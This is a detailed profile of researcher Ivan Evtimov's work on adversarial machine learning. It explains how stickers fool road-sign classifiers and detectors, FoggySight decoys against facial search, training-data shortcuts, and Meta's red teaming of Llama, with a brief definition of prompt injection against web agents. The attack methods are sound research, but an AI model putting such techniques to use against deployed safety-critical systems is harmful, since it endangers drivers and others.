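# Ivan Evtimov: from security research at the University of Washington to Meta AI

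## Doctoral study and the road sign attacks, 2017 to 2018

Ivan Evtimov is a computer security researcher who studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail. He introduced himself on a page of Lafayette College, in Pennsylvania, as a computer science major in the class of 2017. He then went to the University of Washington, where his adviser was Tadayoshi Kohno. Kohno co-directed the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab until 2025, according to his homepage. Evtimov finished his doctorate in 2021 with a dissertation on disrupting machine learning. He next went to Facebook, now Meta, according to the lab's alumni list, as a research scientist on its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find failures before others do.

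A few terms recur throughout his work. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In a physical adversarial example, the attacker changes a real object, such as a road sign, instead of a digital file. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker with white-box access can see a model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Much of the argument over the road sign work is about whether to count each photograph, each video frame, or each whole drive past the sign as an attempt.

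Evtimov's later work at Meta involved web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating websites for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material a model reads, such as a web comment, so that the model follows that text instead of its user. WASP, a 2025 benchmark that Evtimov co-wrote, measures how well web agents resist these attacks.

### Why a digital attack fails on a real sign

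The basic attack uses the same calculus that trains a neural network, as Evtimov explains in *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, a set of slides for a University of Washington course in autumn 2018. Training computes a loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to lower a different loss, one that is low when the network gives the wrong answer he wants. The slides include the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after faint noise is added, "gibbon" with 99.3%.

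Noise of that kind consists of tiny changes to the pixel values of one file. Eykholt, Evtimov and their co-authors wanted changes that would work on an object in the street, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the obstacles. The camera's distance and angle to a sign change as a car approaches, and light, weather and dirt vary too. Digital attacks alter the whole image, including the background, but a physical attacker cannot control what is behind a stop sign. Changes too small for a human eye to see may also be too small for a camera sensor to detect, and a printer cannot reproduce every color that a computer can specify.

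Other researchers had already made physical adversarial examples. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. In both studies, the camera's distance and angle hardly varied.

The road sign team had nine members. Evtimov contributed equally with Kevin Eykholt of the University of Michigan. Chaowei Xiao and Atul Prakash were also at Michigan, Earlence Fernandes and Kohno at Washington, Bo Li and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amir Rahmati at Samsung Research America and Stony Brook University. The first version of the paper, from July 2017, listed Evtimov first, so critics that year referred to "Evtimov et al." The version at CVPR 2018, a leading computer vision conference, listed Eykholt first.

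Their threat model assumes that the attacker can alter things the car will pass but cannot control its software. The attacker also has white-box access to the classifier, the model that labels the sign. Eykholt and colleagues defended this generous assumption by arguing that an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, and that people who design defenses need to know what the strongest attacker can do.

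### The Robust Physical Perturbations method

The team called its algorithm Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for a single pattern of color changes, δ, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M removes every change except where the mask has a one, so the mask keeps the pattern on the sign and determines the pattern's shape. The team designed its masks to look like graffiti, reasoning that people expect vandalism on road signs and ignore it.

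The first term, λ‖M·δ‖ₚ, penalizes the size of the change. The p-norm ‖·‖ₚ measures total magnitude, and the weight λ sets how much subtlety matters relative to success. NPS, the non-printability score, comes from Sharif's eyeglass work. For each color in the pattern, it multiplies the distances between that color and every color the printer can produce, then adds up the products. A color the printer can match exactly contributes zero, because one of the distances is zero.

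The last term gets smaller as the pattern gets better at fooling the classifier. Here f is the classifier, y\* is the false label the attacker wants, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. E is the average over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. The function Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture, so if the sign appears rotated, the pattern rotates with it. Because the search minimizes an average, a pattern that works from only one spot scores badly.

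Some of the pictures were real photographs of signs at various distances and angles and in different light. The team then added synthetic variation by cropping at random, changing the brightness and applying spatial transformations. Concurrent work by Anish Athalye and colleagues used only synthetic variation, which Eykholt and colleagues argue can miss subtle physical effects.

To decide where the stickers should go, the team first ran the optimization with a mask over the entire sign and the L1 norm as the size penalty. That norm favors a few concentrated changes over many scattered ones, so the remaining changes marked the areas where the classifier was weakest. The team put sticker-shaped masks over those areas and ran the optimization again with the L2 norm. An attacker can then print the result, cut it out and stick it on the sign.

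### Tests in the laboratory and from a car

The researchers built the two classifiers they attacked. They trained LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, on the 17 most common signs in a dataset of American road signs, and it reached 91% accuracy on the test set. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German benchmark in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7%.

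For the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off center. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the intended false label and labeled a clean sign correctly from the same position. LISA-CNN labeled a full-size poster of a subtly altered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in every position, with an average confidence of about 81%. Abstract black and white stickers on a real stop sign also succeeded in every position. Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in 66.67% of positions, and LISA-CNN labeled a right-turn sign with an altered arrow as a stop sign in 73.33%. GTSRB-CNN labeled a stop sign with abstract stickers "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of positions.

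These percentages are less exact than they look, since 66.67% means ten of fifteen positions. Some of the successes were also narrow. For the sign with abstract stickers, seen from five feet away at 15 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned 0.39 confidence to a speed limit sign and 0.30 to a stop sign.

For the drive-by tests, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove past at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a real car would sample frames and take a majority vote. Against LISA-CNN, the poster succeeded in 100% of the sampled frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8%. Against GTSRB-CNN, the stickers succeeded in 87.5%. The team also tested the method on a microwave oven. When it had one sticker on it, Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, labeled it a phone in 90% of positions.

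Before classifying any picture, the researchers cropped it by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they later cropped semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended false label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%, respectively. The attack therefore did not require a perfect crop, but someone still had to find the sign first.

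### The dispute over detectors

In a car, that job falls to an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a whole scene and labels each box. A group at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign argued that detectors would be much harder to mislead. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), their first objection, came out the same July, before RP2, and tested older attacks. The group printed altered stop signs and photographed them. From half a meter, the detector YOLO found signs altered with one of the attacks 45% as often as clean prints. From a meter and a half, it found them 96% as often. The group also drove toward altered signs with a camera on the windshield. YOLO labeled one of them a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, so a majority vote over the frames would have corrected the mistake.

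Lu and colleagues admitted that their attack on the detector was crude, because it spent effort changing outputs unrelated to stop signs. They ended by asking whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. Within weeks, RP2 showed that this was possible for classifiers.

The Illinois group did not think this settled the matter. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the road sign team's own photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. The group wrote that an attack on a road sign classifier is "of no particular interest in and ...", because no application has to label pictures already cropped to the sign.

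The critics suggested that cropping may partly explain RP2's robustness to distance, because a distant sign and a near one look much alike when cut out closely and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Detectors can also use an object's surroundings as evidence, and they draw their boxes imprecisely, so a pattern must survive shifts within the box. The attack lost some strength under such shifts in the random-crop tests but kept most of it. That result doesn't change the fact that the detectors succeeded on the team's own videos, and on that narrower question the critics were right. They were careful to claim only that there was not yet evidence of a physical example that defeats a detector, and they thanked Evtimov and his co-authors for sharing data and commenting on the manuscript.

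The team replied in full the next year with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), presented at the security workshop WOOT. Florian Tramèr of Stanford University joined the group for the paper, which adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. YOLO v2 divides a scene into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The new loss took the highest stop sign probability across all boxes, and the optimization lowered it until it fell below the detector's threshold. The team called this a disappearance attack.

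Early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so the team placed and rotated the sign at random in each round of the optimization. They also replaced the p-norm with total variation, which penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. This change produced smoother patterns that a camera could register from farther away.

They then filmed the altered signs, starting 30 feet away, and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They designed the patterns with white-box access to YOLO v2 and ran the videos through Faster R-CNN as a black-box test.

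| Attack and setting | YOLO v2, white-box | Faster R-CNN, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 189 of 220 frames (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 frames (85.0%) | 146 of 248 frames (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) | 84 of 209 frames (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) | 47 of 249 frames (18.9%) |

The YOLO column shows that a physical pattern can defeat a standard detector in most frames, which answers the October objection. The outdoor Faster R-CNN figures are much weaker, and they come closest to a real attacker's position. Both columns may overstate the attack's success somewhat. Eykholt and colleagues gave no matching count for a clean sign, so some of the misses could be the detectors' ordinary errors. Their version of Faster R-CNN also reported an object only at 80% confidence or more.

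The same paper introduced a creation attack, in which stickers on a wall or cupboard make a detector report stop signs that are not there. The attack worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, and the authors called these results preliminary.

By then the critics had revised their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry built physical objects that defeated detectors, though their method needed large, visible changes. Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues did the same to Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter* (2018), with patterns a human would probably notice.

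*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection, unrelated to detectors. It pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down, with far less effort and no expertise. Cars must cope with missing signs in any case, since signs blow over in the wind. The objection seems like common sense for the disappearance attack, because a bag also makes a sign disappear.

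Stickers have an advantage over a bag because passers-by may leave them in place. It was unclear whether they would, and Evtimov's slides list "Have we successfully hidden the perturbations from casual observers?" among the open questions.

### Tests on commercial cars

Another question in the slides is whether systems in actual use are vulnerable. Eykholt and colleagues had attacked a detector in isolation, and they said they did not know whether the attack would work against a car's full control system.

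Other groups later tried such attacks on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently misled a commercial car's sign recognition, and described this as the first such success. Jia, Lu and colleagues also reported success against a production car in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Each result concerned a single model of car.

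Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University, ran the broadest test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands and drove them at 5 miles per hour toward altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They tried three published attacks that hide signs, including the 2018 version of RP2, which they had to rebuild because its code was not public. They designed the patterns using two publicly available detectors and counted an attack as successful when the car failed to display the sign to the driver.

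The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They succeeded in all three runs for the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. One of those two used RP2 stickers designed on Faster R-CNN, which hid a stop sign from one car every time, although the 2018 paper had reported a success rate of only 18.9% for outdoor stickers in its black-box test. The attack that Jia and colleagues had used successfully on a car failed on all four cars.

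Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to a design they call spatial memorization. In three of the four cars, a sign detected for one second stayed in the system's memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, until the car passed the spot. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign if the attack lapses even once.

They turned this into a formula that multiplies the attack's success rates over successive stretches of the approach, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. With five stretches and 50% success in each, a hiding attack works about 3% of the time. RP2 with white-box access averaged 56.8% success over frames but 6.6% on the new measure. The score was low mainly because the attack hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters away.

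Memorization cannot fully explain the results, however, because the one car that did not store signs still resisted every attack, and the car that RP2 defeated did store them. Wang and colleagues call memorization one major factor and leave open why the defeated car's stop sign function was so weak. They also tested each combination only three times, in bright sun and at walking pace or slightly faster, so more runs or other conditions could give different results.

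An attack that creates a false sign, by contrast, needs to succeed only once. With the same five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, it works about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated a rate of 98.2% on their measure for a sign-creating version of RP2 with white-box access, but they did so on an academic detector and tried only hiding attacks on the four cars. They also did not test the original 2017 attack, which turns one sign into another. Its effect on a car would depend partly on whether a later reading of a sign overwrites the one in memory.

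## Law, deployed systems and privacy, 2018 to 2021

Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to mislead a car never breaks into the car's computer, so it is unclear whether American law would treat the attack as hacking. Ryan Calo and David O'Hair, of the University of Washington's law school, took up this question with Evtimov, Fernandes and Kohno in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), eight months after the first road sign paper.

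### Whether fooling a machine counts as hacking

The group studied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, as it stood in 2018. The Act prohibits accessing a "protected computer" without authorization, a term courts have read broadly enough to include mobile phones. It also prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorization. Unless the computer belongs to the government, this offense also requires serious harm, such as an injury, a threat to public safety or $5,000 in damage.

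In one of the paper's five hypothetical cases, an engineer at a driverless car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that the company's cars speed up instead of stopping. The founder takes his own cars off the road and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and hits another vehicle, and someone is hurt.

A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted "information" from the sign to the car and endangered the public. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court counted as a transmission a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch center, and Calo and colleagues found that courts tend to read the Act more broadly when public safety is at stake. The Act would almost certainly apply if the founder caused the same crash by breaking into the car and altering its firmware.

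The founder's lawyer could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure and violated no terms of service. It also seems a stretch to say that changing the scenery transmits code or commands to every car that passes. In *United States v. Kane*, a man found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable, because he had not circumvented anything. The ruling is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

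Calo and colleagues thought the two sides were about equally strong. The founder would be unlikely to go free either way, since he had no right to alter the sign and someone was hurt. The more important question is how a conviction under this particular law would affect other people. In another of the cases, a shoplifter wears makeup that causes a store's face recognition cameras to identify her as someone else. Legally, she has done much the same as the founder. A traveler who wears such makeup at an airport might violate the Act because the cameras there belong to the government, even if she harms no one.

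The group also worried that a broad reading of the Act could deter people from testing real systems for flaws, because the Act has no exemption for research. They feared that a narrow reading could leave companies with no duty to make their products hard to fool. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies with poor security, but it has always focused on break-ins.

Calo and colleagues acknowledged a possible tension between defining hacking narrowly for prosecutors and defining security broadly for companies. They suggested that the Commission could treat poor resistance to known tricks as a separate kind of unfair practice. This seems a good answer, because a company's duty to build a sturdy product need not depend on whether the attacker committed a crime. They also recommended clarifying the Act and exempting research into AI resilience.

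### Securing the system around the model

During an internship at Microsoft Research, Evtimov joined a team with full access to machine learning systems used by millions of people. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reported what they learned from attacking those systems. The paper does not name the product or give measurements of the attacks, so readers have to take its observations on trust. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Disrupting Machine Learning* (2021), Evtimov wrote that he could not name some of his collaborators "for the sake of secrecy".

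Most research at the time tried to protect models against tiny changes to pixels. The Microsoft team found that most realistic attackers could not make such changes and had no reason to limit themselves to them. Cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. This agrees with the earlier objection that a vandal could simply put a bag over the stop sign.

The team also found that the weaknesses were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, rather than in the models themselves. For example, if a model that should reject invalid inputs accepts one, the models after it process data they cannot handle. An attacker who chose that data can then compromise the whole system, and making each model more accurate does not fix this.

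But the surrounding system can also make an attack harder. Evtimov and colleagues borrowed the principle of work factor from a 1975 paper on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Since perfect security is usually impossible, the principle aims to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Even attackers who knew the code and models thoroughly seldom succeeded on the first try, so a system could stop responding after several suspicious inputs, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. In video, the effect of a physical adversarial example varied widely from frame to frame, so a system could treat inconsistent predictions as a sign of an attack.

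Some standard security practices were hard to apply. Programmers normally check for invalid inputs, and a car should likewise ignore a printed picture of a road sign, but the datasets used to train detectors did not label printed signs separately from real ones. Updates were also slow. Some systems stored a model's outputs for later use, so engineers had to run the old version alongside the new one until the new one had produced enough data. As a result, known flaws often remained unfixed for a long time.

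The team recommended leaving the main model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defenses that engineers could replace quickly. They acknowledged that guard models would probably be vulnerable to adversarial examples too, and that nobody knew whether one input could fool both the guard and the main model. The argument for securing the whole system is still persuasive because it does not require any single part to be reliable. The team also proposed a shared public database of failures, like the existing one for flaws in ordinary software.

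### Attackers with partial knowledge

Evtimov also worked with researchers at Facebook to test attacks under realistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked six classifiers that use a meme's picture and text together to judge whether it is hateful. "Gray box" means that the attacker knows part of the system, a case between white box and black box. The attack success rates below count only memes that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

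| What the attacker has | Altered image | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | up to 98% | 25–30% |
| The training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| A public component that processes the image | 45% | not tested |
| Machine learning skill only | 12–17% | not tested |
| Neither access nor skill | 5–8% | 9–15% |

Attackers who had only the training data fooled the most vulnerable classifier 73% of the time when they changed both the picture and the text. Even without an attack, these classifiers answered a yes-or-no question correctly only about 60% of the time, so some of their correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

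The third row of the table matters most in practice. Several classifiers used an object detector that anyone could download. The attacker altered the picture in a hateful meme until this detector processed it like a harmless picture paired with the same words. This attack worked about as well as one with access to the training data. Developers still often combine open-source parts with proprietary ones, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes partial knowledge as particularly relevant to current models for this reason.

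### FoggySight: hiding a face among decoys

In his last two doctoral projects, Evtimov used the same methods to protect people from machine learning. The first dealt with facial search services such as Clearview AI, which collect photos from social media and use them to identify strangers. A neural network converts each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photos of the same person. When a customer submits a new photo, the service finds the stored photos with the most similar embeddings and returns the profiles they came from.

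Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) showed in *FoggySight* that a person cannot escape recognition just by altering every photo she posts from now on so that the network places it far from her real position. The service already holds unaltered photos of her, and these still match an unaltered snapshot that someone takes of her on the street. In their test, a person who could alter all her stored photos appeared among the 100 nearest results in only about 10% of searches, but the rate rose steeply when she could alter only three quarters of them.

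FoggySight leaves the old photos where they are and crowds them out of the results. It works as follows:

1. Other users, called protectors, take photos of themselves and alter them slightly so that the network places them near the protected person. To a human, these decoys still look like the protectors.
2. The protectors post the decoys publicly under their own names.
3. The service collects the decoys along with everything else.
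4. When someone searches for the protected person, the nearest results are mostly decoys, which lead to many different people.

To make a decoy from a photo x, a protector looks for the change δ that solves

minimize D( f(x + δ), v ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here f is the network, v is the target position near the protected person, and D is the distance between two embeddings. A larger ε makes the decoy more effective but the change more visible.

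The protected person was still the top result in 80% to 90% of searches when all the protectors aimed at the same photo of her, but in only about 20% when each aimed at a randomly chosen photo of her. Aiming at the average of her embeddings did somewhat worse in that comparison, but it took effect with fewer decoys, and the team used it in the later tests.

The scheme also needs many protectors for each person. If one protector supplied most of the decoys, the service would identify that protector as the person in the photo, and any harm the searcher intended would fall on the protector instead.

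The number of decoys needed depends on what the protectors know. Evtimov and colleagues wrote that two to four decoys per unaltered photo are enough if the protectors have the service's network, but elsewhere in the paper they said it takes five or more just to bring the protected person's share of top results below 50%. They needed 36 decoys per unaltered photo, with much larger changes to each, to bring correct identifications below 10% on Microsoft's Azure Face service, whose internals they could not see. At that rate, someone with 50 photos already in the database would need 1,800 decoys.

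That would take a lot of organizing, and the evidence comes from only 19 people with 50 photos each. The team said that FoggySight could create doubt about who is in a photo but was "absolutely not sufficient" for anyone who must not be found. They did not test whether a service could detect and discard the decoys. They thought services were unlikely to adopt networks hardened against adversarial examples, because these tend to be less accurate on ordinary photos.

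The service can also install a new network at any time and recompute every position, while the decoys already posted stay the same. Those decoys then help only to the extent that their effect carries over to the new network. The Azure result suggests that some of it can, but with serious drawbacks, and it covers only one service.

### Adversarial shortcuts: making a dataset useless for training

The second project protected images from being used to train models at all. It relied on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the label is about. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) gives the example of models that failed to recognize cows without grass behind them.

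Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, added shortcuts to a dataset on purpose. They gave every image in a class the same kind of mark, so that a model could learn the marks and ignore the objects. On ordinary images, which have no marks, the model would then have little to go on. They tried three kinds of mark:

- **Pixel patterns:** a few scattered color values, in the same places for every image in the class, set to maximum brightness.
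- **Watermarks:** a semi-transparent handwritten number that identifies the class.
- **Brightness patterns:** overlapping squares in which the image is slightly lighter or darker, arranged identically across the class.

The pixel pattern has the simplest formula. For an image x in class k,

x′ = (1 − Δₖ) ⊙ x + Δₖ · x_max

Δₖ is a grid of zeros and ones for that class, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The image's value becomes x_max, the brightest possible, wherever the grid has a one, and stays the same everywhere else.

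On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, models trained on the original data reached more than 70% accuracy on unmodified test images. Models trained on data with any of the three marks reached 40% at most. The pixel pattern changed an average of 22 of the 3,072 color values in each image. With a competing method by Liam Fowl and colleagues, accuracy reached up to 60%, though stronger settings might have lowered it.

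On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from more than 50% to less than 30% when the training images were marked with pixel patterns or watermarks. The model reached up to 90% accuracy on those training images, so it had learned the marks well. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so despite these losses the models had still learned something about the objects.

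Evtimov and colleagues also tried to undo their own protection. Adding random noise to the images or randomly cropping, rotating and recoloring them did not help against the pixel patterns. But the random changes defeated the brightness patterns at the mild setting, although the team had designed these patterns to be the hardest to remove. The team suggested a stronger setting, which makes the patterns easier to see.

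*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) is a more serious threat. It trained a filter together with the classifier to find and erase suspicious marks. One planted shortcut, a colored dot, had cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 28.5%. The filter removed almost all the damage from the planted shortcuts without reducing accuracy on clean data. The paper did not test Evtimov's shortcuts. His watermarks seem the most exposed because, like the planted shortcuts, they are confined to one part of the image, while his brightness patterns cover much of it. Anyone who has already downloaded a protected dataset can retrain with a new filter whenever one appears, and the owner cannot strengthen the marks in that copy.

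The method also assumes that one party controls the dataset. In the experiments, every training image carried the mark for its class. A photographer whose pictures are mixed with millions of unmarked ones does not control the dataset.

### The dissertation

Evtimov combined the road sign attacks, FoggySight and adversarial shortcuts in his 2021 dissertation. Its central idea is that the weaknesses of computer vision models have a "duality". They are a danger when a model steers a car, so designers need to know about them early, but they also give people a defense against models that identify strangers or learn from pictures without their owners' consent.

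He described the shortcuts project as a missing kind of access control. Techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, can let someone train a model on images without seeing them. No existing technique let people see images while preventing machines from learning from them.

The two halves of the argument conflict, because a technique that makes a car's model ignore stickers might also make a search service's model ignore decoys. The Microsoft paper had acknowledged that its advice could equally help operators of illegitimate surveillance, but held that better security would do more good than harm overall. The dissertation does not say how to strengthen one kind of model without also strengthening the other.

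For safety-critical models, Evtimov proposed continuing to look for failures and building safeguards around the model, since an infallible model may be impossible. He argued that technical privacy protections would ultimately need support from law and custom. If people consider facial search too dangerous, he wrote, they should regulate and perhaps restrict it, as well as disrupt it. They would also need a legal basis for claiming ownership of their data.

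The law could also affect the people using these defenses. Calo and colleagues could not say whether the teenagers in one of their cases, who feed misleading pictures to a company's credit rating model, were hacking it. FoggySight's protectors would also feed misleading pictures to a search service, although they would post them on their own profiles and wait for the service to take them.

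## Robustness and red teaming at Meta, 2021 to 2024

Evtimov's papers show only roughly when he moved to Meta. In a study of hateful memes that he and colleagues published in November 2020, he listed the University of Washington as his affiliation, with a footnote saying he had done the work at Facebook AI. He had therefore worked at the company before he finished his dissertation, which a University of Washington list dates to June 2021. By December 2022 he was listing Meta AI as his affiliation. Sources give different names for his team. The Security and Privacy Research Lab's *People* page lists him on the AI red team, Kohno's list of former students on a University of Washington page gives "Responsible AI Robustness & Safety", and a conference biography from August 2024 gives "Gen AI Trust & Safety".

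### Several shortcuts at once

At Meta, Evtimov studied shortcuts that get into datasets by accident, having planted them deliberately in his last doctoral project to spoil a dataset for training. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), he and nine co-authors had people compare 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images from ImageNet with typical images of the same class, and mark the differences using 16 factors such as pose and style.

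A month later, a larger study by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested what happens when a dataset contains several shortcuts. Most earlier research on removing shortcuts had assumed there was only one. The title refers to the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. Zhiheng Li, of the University of Rochester, did the work as an intern at Meta, and Evtimov and Mark Ibrahim contributed equally.

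They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The model had to label the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. In the training images, 95% of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The background and object were chosen independently, so both matched the car in 90.25% of the training images (0.95 × 0.95) and neither did in 0.25%. In the test images, each matched the car half the time.

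A model with standard training scored 97.6% when the researchers weighted the test images to resemble the training data. The table shows how many percentage points this model and others lost when a clue did not match the car. Group DRO, an established method, gives more weight in training to the groups of images a model handles worst, and it needs shortcut labels to form those groups.

| Training method | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
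|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for the backgrounds alone, the model relied less on the background and more than twice as much on the object. Labels for the objects alone had the opposite effect. Labels for both reduced the model's reliance on the background and increased its reliance on the object, but accuracy on images like the training data fell to 91.6%.

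Some methods infer shortcuts without labels, using the mistakes of a briefly trained model. Li and colleagues found that these methods detect whichever shortcut the model is using at that point in training. After one pass through the data, the model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time. During the second pass, it relied less on the background and more on the object. One such method, Just Train Twice, therefore worsened the model's reliance on the object shortcut when it used mistakes from after the first pass, and on the background shortcut when it used mistakes from after the second.

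### The watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so the team also looked for shortcuts in ImageNet and found a new one. Many training images in the "carton" (cardboard box) class have a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or its contact person. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had learned to rely on the watermark. Its accuracy was 48% on the carton images in the validation set, none of which have the watermark, compared with 76% over all classes.

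To measure the problem, the team put a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut", on every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. More data reduced the effect but did not remove it. CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, still recognized cartons 12 to 16 points more often when they had the watermark. One of the web datasets used to train CLIP also contains watermarked cartons.

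Li and colleagues concluded that the Whac-A-Mole effect also appears on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. For example, training ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36, a difference of three images, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. Training against the watermark increased reliance on the background from 5.19 points to 5.34, which could easily be chance. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion images, provides stronger evidence. One version performed far better than a standard model on drawings and other renditions of objects, but lost 10.39 points when the background changed, compared with 5.36 for the standard model.

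The team designed its own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, because treatments for different shortcuts can interfere with each other. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. The method uses one shared network to extract features and trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the final layers accordingly. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the method reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 points to 6.18 and also reduced reliance on texture and background.

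The method's main limitation is that someone must name the shortcuts in advance. The UrbanCars version was trained on images with swapped backgrounds and objects, which were exactly the shortcuts it needed to ignore. Nobody knew about the carton watermark until this team found it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) pointed out that any set of edited images covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field still lacked a theory of when the Whac-A-Mole effect occurs.

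### Red teaming Llama and other models

Evtimov also worked on text. With Joanna Bitton and Maya Pavlova, he wrote *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022), which proposed a defense against altered text and found that it worked best when combined with retraining. Aaron Grattafiori helped evaluate the defense. On August 9, 2024, the four presented *Taming the Beast* at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, and described how Meta had red-teamed its Llama 3 language model (Pavlova and Evtimov, 2024).

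Evtimov's biography for the talk lists him as technical lead for red teaming Llama 3, Code Llama (which writes computer code), AudioBox (which generates audio) and Seamless (which translates speech). The abstract says the team looked for new risks that come with new abilities and used automated attacks to test on a larger scale, but it gives no results. The talk was also meant to cover which lessons from decades of computer security apply to AI and which do not.

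Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes red-teaming exercises with employees, contract workers and outside vendors over several months. Meta used the testers' findings in further safety training and checked how many of the old successful prompts still worked on each new version. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the measure of how often testers succeeded fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Evtimov's biography does not list Llama 2, but some of the people who tested it went on to test Code Llama.

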